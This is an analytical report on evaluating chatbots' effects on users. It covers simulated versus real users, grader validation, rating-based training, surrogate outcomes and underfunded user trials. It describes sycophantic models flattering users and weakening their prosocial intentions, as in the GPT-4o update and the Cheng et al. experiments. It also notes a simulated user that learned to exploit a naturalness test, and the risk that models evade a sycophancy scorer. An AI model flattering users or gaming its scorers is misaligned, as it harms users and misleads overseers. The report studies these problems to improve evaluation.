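*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real shoppers on 18 tasks from τ-bench, a popular test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests such as returning an order. The agent was always GPT-4o. The real shoppers came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

The simulated shoppers used polite phrases in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures they examined with simulated shoppers, but only 24% of those with people. Real shoppers more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A company that relied on simulation might therefore focus on the agent's mistakes and neglect customers' confusion.

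Seshadri and colleagues measured the overall gap by comparing the agent's success rates with simulated and real users at six levels of difficulty and averaging the differences. For US participants, the gap was 15 percentage points. This probably overstates the problem, because the researchers graded difficulty by how often the simulated user succeeded in five attempts, and a simulated user that fails a task all five times may still succeed on the sixth. But the grading method can't easily explain the differences between groups of people, who all drew from the same tasks.

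The gap was largest for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20 points, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent also completed fewer of their tasks, 39% compared with 51%. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33% and 52%, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Outside the United States, where all the participants were under 35, the gap ranged from 16 points in Kenya to 19 in India, compared with 13 for Standard American English speakers under 35.

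*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulated users on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, which tended to give all the details at once and rarely showed impatience. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

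The researchers also asked models to fill in the survey that people completed after each conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed and whether it was worth using again. Evaluators therefore can't treat a simulated user's opinion as evidence of how a product feels to use.

### Checking the grader

Most of these tests also rely on a model to judge the replies, and its judgements need checking. *VERA-MH* tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early version in which 15 clinicians rated the same conversations as the model grader. The clinicians called the chatbot's behaviour "Actively Damaging" 7% of the time, and the grader never did. But the clinicians often disagreed with each other too. Their ratings matched 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected risk and 36% of the time on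 whether it responded appropriately.

The team then narrowed the questions and arranged them in a set order. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 among clinicians and at least 0.77 between clinicians and model graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It makes sense to check agreement among clinicians first, since a grader can't match experts who don't roughly agree with one another. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) also first established that clinicians were consistent with one another, then used their consensus to check the grader.

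People agree less about autonomy. For HumanAgencyBench, 468 people graded 900 replies. On a similar scale, o3's scores agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individuals agreed with the average of the other people at only 0.32. The model was closer to the group's view than a typical person was. But because people disagree so much, even the scores of a grader that matched the average perfectly would reflect one side of a dispute about what supports autonomy.

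Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance that the company published in 2026 alongside a grant programme, sets out what it considers a rigorous test. Its main criteria are:

- Define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, cite the evidence for why it matters, and score separate qualities separately.
- Count needless refusals as failures as well as harmful replies, and include cases of different severity.
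- Use realistic conversations, often with several turns, in the kind of product the claim is about. Allow for differences between regions and languages, and include images or audio where they matter.
- Involve clinicians and other experts in the design. Compare the grader's verdicts with theirs, report the agreement and read some of the transcripts.
- Run the test several times and release enough material for others to reproduce it. As a rough guide, use at least 100 items for complex conversations or 1,000 for single messages.
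- Be open about how simulated users may differ from real ones, and check against real use where possible.

By these standards, the main weakness of HumanAgencyBench is that each test is a single message. ImpactBench uses longer conversations, and in 83% of the cases its outside experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the grader. But the grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models being tested, and Anthropic lists using models to grade themselves or related models as a common fault. Luna ranked second for desirable behaviour, just behind a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Both rankings may be accurate, but a grader from another company would have made them more convincing.

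A test could meet all of Anthropic's criteria without measuring anyone's wellbeing, so a company should describe a good result as evidence about how its model behaves.

### Can better simulated users close the gap?

Researchers who build simulated users are trying to fix these problems. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) distinguishes simulated users that sound like people from those that lead to the same results as people. The first kind is easier to achieve. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 people rated the realism of simulated conversations 4.15 out of 5 on average, but a realistic conversation can still end differently from a real one.

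Telling a model to act more like a person may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their findings, some of the simulated user's habits became more human, but the gap in task success grew from 18 to 29 points.

Training simulated users on real conversations has worked better. Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their data and tested it on the remaining questions. The correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy rose from about 0.4 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. For Llama, however, the model's own free-text accuracy, with no simulated user, already gave a correlation of 0.61.

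*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a better result on τ-bench, where its trained simulated user had a 7-point gap in task success, compared with 19 points for GPT-5.5. Zhou and colleagues found a gap of about 8 points between separate groups of real people. A simulated user this good may be an adequate substitute on average for routine customer-service testing, but a developer would still need to check it for different groups of customers. However, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that a simulated user trained against a fixed test of naturalness could learn to exploit the test's flaws and become easier to tell apart from a person. Updating the test during training helped prevent this.

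Wellbeing is harder to simulate than customer service. A simulated shopper can complete a return as a real one can, but a simulated widow has no loneliness for a robot to relieve. If a language model playing her writes that she feels better after a month, that is a prediction about real widows. Researchers could train a model to make these predictions more accurate, but they would need results from trials with real people to train and check it, and new results when the product or its users changed substantially. Simulation might reduce the number of trials needed, but it couldn't replace them all.

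A more modest use of simulated users is to screen systems before real people test them. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many systems in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A companion robot's developers could start with ten versions of its software, discard those that give dangerous advice or invent appointments, and test two of the rest with users. They shouldn't pick those two based on small differences in score, since even GPT-4o's 25-point lead over Llama mostly disappeared when people used the two models.

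### When is a model-only test enough?

A model-only test is enough when the claim is about a system's output and that output would be right or wrong for any user in the relevant setting. In the medical trial, for example, a chatbot told someone in the UK to ring the Australian emergency number. A tester can find that fault without recruiting users.

If a claim depends on how users respond, simulated users are enough only if someone has shown that they lead to the same results as real people. That check has to measure the same outcome as the claim, with a similar product and similar users. For example, a shop could compare how often simulated customers return orders with how often real customers of different ages and dialects do.

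Without that evidence, a claim about what people understand, decide, feel or can do for themselves needs a trial with real users. Almost all claims that a product improves wellbeing or autonomy currently need one. A serious failure in a model-only test can justify holding such a product back, but a pass only justifies moving on to a user trial.

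## Can ratings and time spent stand in for lasting benefit?

A company with users can collect evidence from them without running a trial. For example, it can record how people rate a chatbot's replies and whether they break off conversations, return the next day or cancel their subscriptions. These short-term signals cost almost nothing to collect. If they tracked lasting benefit, a developer could use them to monitor its users' wellbeing and would have little need for a year-long study.

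### How short-term signals shape a product

Short-term signals affect a chatbot from training onwards. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model that scores each reply. The gap between two scores predicts what share of people would choose the higher-scoring reply (in the usual formula, a gap of 1 means 73%). Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce more high-scoring replies.

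This procedure does not measure what happens to the user later. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true on any one evening. After weeks of such answers, the user may have put off looking honestly at the relationship, but no single comparison of answers would measure that effect.

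Before releasing a new version, a company usually runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. An A/B test is a randomised controlled trial, but it measures the wrong outcome for judging lasting benefit, because a thumbs-up is weak evidence of how the product affects the user's life.

After release, companies track how many people come back. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and reports record numbers of daily and weekly users as a sign of growth. Return visits are probably a better sign of usefulness than minutes of use, since people tend to abandon tools that waste their time. But people can also return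 because they have become dependent, and people who have benefited may have no reason to return. The wellbeing app Mindsurf would have looked like a failure if judged by retention, even though the women in the Mexican trial kept their gains after most had stopped using it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how favourable signals led to a bad release.

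OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

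The combined update generally did well in automated tests too, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no specific test for sycophancy, so there was no score to support their concern. The company gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

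Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that such a process involves hundreds of signals and says that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky". This helps explain why a few uneasy testers lost the argument, but good scores on hundreds of signals offer little reassurance about a fault that none of them measures.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and the fuller account called the release "the wrong call".

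The episode is good evidence that ratings and an A/B test can favour a version that its maker finds unacceptable within days. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused the problem, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish the ratings. Neither account reports measuring users' wellbeing. User feedback also helped to expose the fault after the full public release, so it is still useful for detecting problems.

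Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to add tests for sycophancy. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that a full fix would need larger changes to how companies train models. OpenAI did change its training for GPT-5, released that August, by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. An October update, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

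According to a notice quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after some users found it too formal, adding touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Those tests measure what the chatbot writes, not how its users are doing.

### Advice that people prefer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what flattering advice does to people who like it. They first measured how common such advice is. Across 11 models, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided they were, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

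The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those with the sycophantic chatbot were about 1 point more convinced that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

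In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a single reply. The results were similar, and whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like had no detectable effect on how people judged the conflict. Participants trusted the reply more when told that a person had written it, but the flattery affected them about equally whoever they thought wrote it. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

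These are effects on intentions after one exchange, and nobody followed up to see whether participants repaired their relationships. The comparison chatbot also took a side, so its disapproval may account for part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as agreement. Some participants in the live experiment may also have been in the right, and for them less willingness to apologise might be a good result. Even so, a developer relying on participants' ratings would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot without learning anything about its effect on participants' relationships.

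Side-by-side choices have the same limitation. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third or so expected if all three were equally attractive. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. Selecting a chatbot by preference would therefore have favoured the sycophantic one, which did worse than the neutral one on social satisfaction in the team's three-week trial.

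### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have relied on short-term signals for much longer. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter, now X, in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to, share or linger over a post. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the posts in random order. Because each user judged both sets, differences between people could not explain the results.

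The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side. When asked whether they wanted to see posts like these, readers rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political posts lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so for politics, time spent and stated preferences moved in opposite directions.

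Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the posts by what users said they wanted. The selected posts were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because the ranking dropped posts by political opponents and posts attacking the user's own side. The share of posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. The ranking had only about twenty posts to choose from for each user, so a platform with millions might do better.

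Asking people what they want removes some of the distortion, but it still measures their immediate opinion of a post. The study covered one moment for each user, so it can't show whether a different ranking would have left anyone happier or less hostile months later. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility.

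### Choosing the best of ten versions

How much a company gains by following a signal depends on the correlation, r, between the signal and true lasting benefit across the versions it might release. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a chatbot and picks the one with the highest average rating. Suppose also that ratings and benefit are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line with scatter around it. A version whose rating is s standard deviations above average can then be expected to have a benefit r × s standard deviations above average. The highest of ten ratings is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so:

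expected gain in benefit = 1.54 × r

| Correlation between signal and benefit | Best of 10 versions | Best of 100 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.31 | −0.50 |

Gains are measured relative to picking a version at random, in standard deviations of benefit between versions. If the versions' effects on the Warwick-Edinburgh wellbeing scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, choosing by a signal with r = 0.3 gains about half a point. The chosen version will still be worse than average about a third of the time. With r = −0.2, the developer would do better to pick at random, and trying more versions increases the expected loss.

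The correlation r is hard to estimate. Suppose a developer measured the lasting benefit of all ten versions perfectly, which would take ten long trials, and found a correlation of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the developer still wouldn't know whether following the ratings helps or harms people. The answer probably depends on how the versions differ. Better-rated versions are likely to be better for people if some versions invent facts and others don't, but the experiments on sycophancy suggest that r could be negative if the versions differ mostly in how much they flatter.

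### Goodhart's law

A company can also change the correlation by acting on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A small invented model shows how this can happen to ratings. Suppose a chatbot's rating is its quality plus its flattery, while its lasting benefit is its quality minus its flattery. If quality and flattery vary independently between versions, the correlation between rating and benefit is:

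r = (variance of quality − variance of flattery) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of flattery)

In the first batch of ten versions, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and flattery 0.5. Ratings and benefit have a correlation of 0.6, and picking the best-rated version raises benefit by about 1 point, so the team starts training on ratings. Flattery is easier to produce than quality, and in the next batch its standard deviation is 1.5. The correlation is now −0.38, and picking the best-rated version lowers benefit by about 1.1 points. But that version's rating is 2.8 points above its batch's average, compared with 1.7 in the first batch, so the team's dashboard shows a larger improvement than before.

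A company that once checked its ratings against lasting benefit therefore has to check them again after training on them. The same caution applies to the sycophancy score OpenAI now uses as a reward, because a model could learn to avoid the phrases the scorer recognises as flattery while still telling people what they want to hear. The risk would be smaller if people or models that played no part in the training also judged the replies.

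### When can an early measure replace a late one?

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. Learning whether a drug prevents heart attacks can take ten years, so they would rather measure blood pressure after ten weeks if they can use it to predict the result. An early measure that stands in for the final outcome is called a surrogate outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a demanding condition for a valid one. Once researchers know a person's surrogate outcome, also knowing which treatment the person received should not help them predict the final outcome.

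Suppose a company wants to use mood after one month as a surrogate for loneliness after a year. Two otherwise similar women report the same good mood after a month, but only one uses a companion chatbot. Under Prentice's condition, the company should expect them to be equally lonely at the end of the year. That expectation would be wrong if, after a month, the chatbot user had stopped calling her friends but did not yet miss them.

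*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) identifies two ways the condition can fail. The product may affect the final outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as with the neglected friends. Or something unmeasured may affect both the surrogate and the final outcome. For example, sociable people may be happier after a month and less lonely after a year whatever the product does. A company that compared happy and unhappy people would then overestimate how much loneliness it could prevent by improving mood. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

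The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many early measures into a surrogate index, which makes it more likely that at least one measure will reflect each way the technology affects the long-term outcome. Researchers first use older data to work out how the early measures predict that outcome. They then run a short trial, calculate each participant's predicted outcome and compare the groups' averages.

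For example, older data might show that wellbeing after a year is 0.5 points higher for each extra point of wellbeing after a month, and 0.3 points higher for each extra weekly hour with friends. If a new chatbot raises one-month wellbeing by 2 points but cuts time with friends by two hours a week, the index predicts a gain in one-year wellbeing of 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 points. A company that left out the hours with friends would have predicted a gain of about 1 point.

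*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this method. Assignment in the short trial must be as good as random, the early measures must together satisfy Prentice's condition, and they must predict the long-term outcome the same way in the old data as in the new trial. The last assumption is especially worrying for chatbots. In data from before people had AI companions, someone who felt understood every day probably had a close friend or partner, and the feeling may predict something different when it comes from software.

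Researchers can at least check how well an index predicts the long-term outcome. *The long-term effect of childhood exposure to technology using surrogates* (2022) tested one on 120,851 people whose data were not used to build it, and the combined measures predicted the outcome much better than any single measure. An index that predicts well can still be wrong about the effect of a new product. To find out, researchers have to wait and compare the predicted effect with the real one.

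*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared short-term measures of an eight-week price discount's effect with 18 months of actual revenue. An index based on the first month alone gave a noticeably different estimate from indexes based on longer periods, probably because customers had not yet faced the price rise when the discount ended. Targeting discounts directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice.

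A company can make this kind of check routine with a long-term holdout group. When it releases a new version, it keeps a small random share of users on the old one for perhaps a year. After a month it uses the index to predict the new version's effect on wellbeing, and after a year it measures the actual difference between the groups. If the predicted effect was a gain of 0.4 points and wellbeing fell by 0.5, the index has missed something important. A correct prediction is encouraging but isn't conclusive, because an index that works for a new memory feature may fail for a warmer personality. The company would want results from several holdouts covering different kinds of change.

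Large companies could run these holdouts more easily than anyone else. Detecting an effect as small as d = 0.05 with 90% power takes about 8,400 people in each group, which is less than 0.01% of the users of a service with 100 million. To validate a surrogate for wellbeing, the company would have to give a questionnaire to some users in both groups, including people who had stopped using the product, because revenue and return visits don't measure wellbeing. Holdouts are unsuitable for urgent safety fixes. For example, it would have been wrong to keep some people on the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for a year to measure its effects.

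### Long-term goals and the charge of paternalism

Some researchers want developers to go further and train chatbots for long-term benefit. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that current training rests on the false assumption that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them. They review evidence of harms that build up slowly, including a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity early on but gradually eroded expertise. They do not blame training alone for such effects.

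They also cite recommender systems as a warning. Platforms that had optimised for clicks and likes later turned to "long-term value", but mostly defined it as continued use, which can coincide with addiction. The same objection applies to OpenAI's interest in return visits.

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider of language models offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. Users would pick a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the coach disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule it.

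To train such a mode, developers need a signal that reflects later outcomes. The easiest option is to reward features of single replies that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's point of view. Developers could also train a model to predict later outcomes from part of a conversation. The hardest option is to ask people days or weeks later whether they regret what they did, and to favour the kinds of conversation that led to less regret. The first two signals are proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them too. The third is also difficult to use because, as Denton and colleagues point out, it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular behaviour of a model, and the evidence usually arrives after developers have built the model.

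Follow-up questions also raise privacy concerns. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies should ask only people who consent and collect as little data as possible. They add that engagement targets already influence people's lives without anyone checking the results. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but records of which users regret leaving their husbands are more sensitive than click counts.

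The most serious objection is paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Most participants in the choice experiment preferred the sycophantic chatbot, so a company that gives them a more critical one is deciding that it knows better. People and cultures disagree about what a good life is. Users may also be strongly attached to the chatbot they already have. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the strong bonds people formed with older models and recommends that companies give several months' notice before withdrawing one.

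In August 2025, OpenAI said that if someone asks, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through and not give an answer. This may protect the autonomy of a user who would otherwise let the chatbot decide. But someone who has thought about it for months and wants a blunt second opinion could reasonably find this patronizing.

Making the wellbeing mode optional answers much of this objection. Someone who switches on a coach has asked for disagreement, much as people pay a personal trainer to make them do exercises they would rather skip. Anderson and colleagues accept that some steering remains, because labels and default settings influence what people choose. The people who would gain most from a coach may be the least likely to want one. An evaluator could test the mode fairly by offering it to a random group and, after several months, comparing everyone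 who was offered it with everyone who was not.

Even with an optional mode, the company must decide how the chatbot should treat people who never change the settings. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If people want an impartial opinion and unknowingly get flattery, a less flattering default would give them more of what they asked for. The charge of paternalism is much stronger when a user knows her chatbot flatters her and likes it. It seems right to let her keep the flattery, provided the company tells her what trials have found about its effects.

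## Are user trials underfunded, and why?

A user trial is underfunded if people would gain more from knowing its result than it costs to run, and nobody pays for it. Large AI companies could follow some of their users for a year at little cost, but published trials of that length are rare. To show that they are underfunded, someone would also need to know what they cost and what people would do with the results, and the available figures mostly count studies.

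### What the counts show

About 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences collected new data from people. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to check 9,556 papers from AAAI (2021 to 2023) and NeurIPS (2021 and 2022), and found 838 that collected such data. In some of these, the only participants were workers labelling data, so the share that tested how a system affects its users is presumably much smaller.

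A similar figure from 2023 instead measures what safety evaluations of generative AI test. Of the evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues collected, 85.6% tested the capability layer, 9.1% the human interaction layer and 5.3% the systemic impact layer (Google DeepMind, 2023). These shares are a rough guide, because they are three years old and cover only evaluations that the researchers and their reviewers knew about. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, but it can't update the 9.1% because it leaves out effects on people and covers only matters such as bias, privacy and energy use.

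Some researchers make claims about people that they don't test. Explainable AI, for instance, is meant to help people understand why a system reached a decision. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate the technique, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. This is probably an undercount, because keyword searches can miss studies. McKee, using a language model, found participants described by terms such as "volunteer" that an earlier keyword search of AI papers had not included. But even if the true number were ten times as high, 93% of the papers would have no such study.

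In other fields, most papers involve users, but only a few users each. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) covers 48 papers on using language models with charts and other graphics. Twenty-five included a user evaluation, with a median of 12 participants. A dozen people are often enough to reveal a confusing menu, but far too few to show whether a product leaves anyone better off. A two-group trial that could detect an effect of d = 0.30 would use 468 people, as many as 39 studies of that size.

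Education has more trials than its best-known figure suggests. In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues report strong causal evidence in 52 of 1,686 papers about AI in education, or 3%. A larger share tested cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which estimate cause and effect without random assignment. Only 32 of the new papers met the reviewers' standard. Some of the others may have failed because they had little to do with schools, but poor design seems to be at least as big a problem as a lack of attempts.

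The evidence is also growing quickly. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in March 2026, drew on just over 800 papers, of which 20 had strong causal evidence. The collection has since doubled, and the number of papers with such evidence has grown 2.6 times. Long-term evidence is still missing. In some American studies, students kept their gains on tests taken three days to a week later, but Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether gains last longer.

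None of these figures measures spending, and nobody seems to have published a total for what companies, governments and charities spend on user trials of AI. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue that the industry relies too much on benchmarks and should invest in testing with real users, but they don't say how much it spends now. They lead organisations that carry out such evaluations, so they have an interest in more investment.

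Paying enough participants to detect an effect of d = 0.10 in a simple five-day trial costs roughly $235,000. That could be more than a university laboratory can raise, but it is very little for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If such companies rarely publish trials of lasting effects, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

### Rewarding what can be measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simplified version with two tasks, rewarding one can lead the employee to put less effort into the other.

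Suppose a team at a chatbot company spends m days a month on increasing the number of daily users, which everyone can see on a dashboard. It spends u days on finding out whether the chatbot leaves people less lonely after a year, which has no number on the dashboard. The company pays a bonus of b for each day's worth of progress on daily users. The team chooses m and u to make this total as large as possible:

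6(m + u) + b × m − ½(m² + u²) − ½ × m × u

The first term is the satisfaction the team gets from either kind of work, and the second is the bonus. The third is the strain of working, which grows faster the more days the team spends on a task. The last term accounts for each task being more tiring the more time the team has already spent on the other, since the same people do both.

The team adds days to a task until one more day would cost as much as it brings in. This happens when 6 + b = m + ½u for daily users and when 6 = u + ½m for loneliness. Solving the two equations gives m = 4 + 4b/3 and u = 4 − 2b/3.

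| Bonus (b) | Days on daily users (m) | Days on loneliness (u) | Value if both kinds of day count equally | Value if a day on loneliness counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With the largest bonus, the team works 50% more and makes three times as much progress on daily users, but it stops studying loneliness. It stops because each day spent on loneliness now reduces its bonus, even though nobody has told it to stop and it finds the subject as interesting as before.

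In this example, the bonus lowers the total only if a day on loneliness is worth more than two days on daily users. A company that counts only its own profit might value the two kinds of work equally and be right, by its own standard, to pay the bonus. If users' wellbeing also counts, the bonus could do harm, and the company would have no reason to notice because the harm doesn't appear on the dashboard.

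The result also depends on the two tasks competing for the same people's time. Without the last term in the formula, the team would spend six days on loneliness whatever the bonus. One remedy that Holmström and Milgrom discuss is therefore to give the tasks to different people. A separate research group whose pay doesn't depend on daily users would have no reason to neglect loneliness, though it would still need a budget from managers who watch the dashboard. (The original model also includes luck in the measurements and employees who dislike risk, which this version leaves out.)

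There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop AI models, and one said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The interviews mainly covered testing and reporting the properties of models, so they are indirect evidence about user trials, and ten people can't represent the industry.

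Academic researchers have a similar problem, except that their reward is publications rather than a bonus. A researcher can run a benchmark overnight and publish an improved score, while a year-long trial might produce one paper, with a null result. Reiter writes in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that he has repeatedly seen language models write emotionally upsetting or inappropriate texts for patients, but has tried and failed to get support for developing benchmarks in this area. He says that people take less interest in a quality that has no standard test, and then see less need to develop one. He adds that researchers often choose a simpler coding benchmark over a more realistic one because the realistic one is complex and expensive to run.

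One researcher's failed attempts are weak evidence about funding in general, since his proposals may have lost to better ones. But others describe the same preference for cheap methods. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), about systems that generate text, reports very little research on what happens when people use these systems in practice. It expresses hope that such studies will be much more common by 2036, but predicts that most evaluations will still use simpler and cheaper techniques.

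Research on visualisation suggests that academic habits matter as well as money. By 2012, more than half of the papers in one survey included a user evaluation, when the median study had nine participants. If reviewers expect a study with users, authors will find a way to run one, though it may be the smallest that reviewers will accept.

### Results that anyone can use

Suppose ten state health programmes are each thinking of buying 1,000 companion robots at $1,500 apiece, or $1.5 million per state. There is a 20% chance that the robots do no good, and a year-long trial costing $890,000 would reveal this in time to cancel the orders. The trial would save each state $300,000 on average, about a third of what the trial costs, and would save the ten states $3 million on average in total. The trial is well worth running, but no state has a financial reason to pay for it alone, and each would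 prefer to wait for another to do so.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Published trial results fit this description well. If a company publishes a trial on the best level of warmth for a chatbot, a rival can read the paper and copy the setting the same day. The developer of a patented drug is better protected, because if a trial shows that the drug works, competitors can't sell it until the patent runs out.

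Companies have more reason to fund a trial when the result applies to one product. The company behind the wellbeing app Mindsurf, for example, can advertise that its app did well in a trial. Commercial incentives should therefore be weakest for trials of general features, such as warmth or memory, and for comparisons with a cheap alternative, such as a soft toy or a phone call. Companies do sometimes publish trials of general features, as Google DeepMind did with personalisation, perhaps to satisfy researchers who want to publish or to gain a reputation for care.

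A company might also avoid a trial because it fears a bad result. Suppose a robot maker thinks there is a 60% chance of a good result, which would add $2 million to its profits, and a 40% chance of a bad one, which would cost it $5 million in lost sales. On average, publishing the result would lose the company $800,000, even before the cost of running the trial. Buyers would benefit from either result. The company could run the trial privately and publish only a good result, but buyers who suspect this have reason to discount it.

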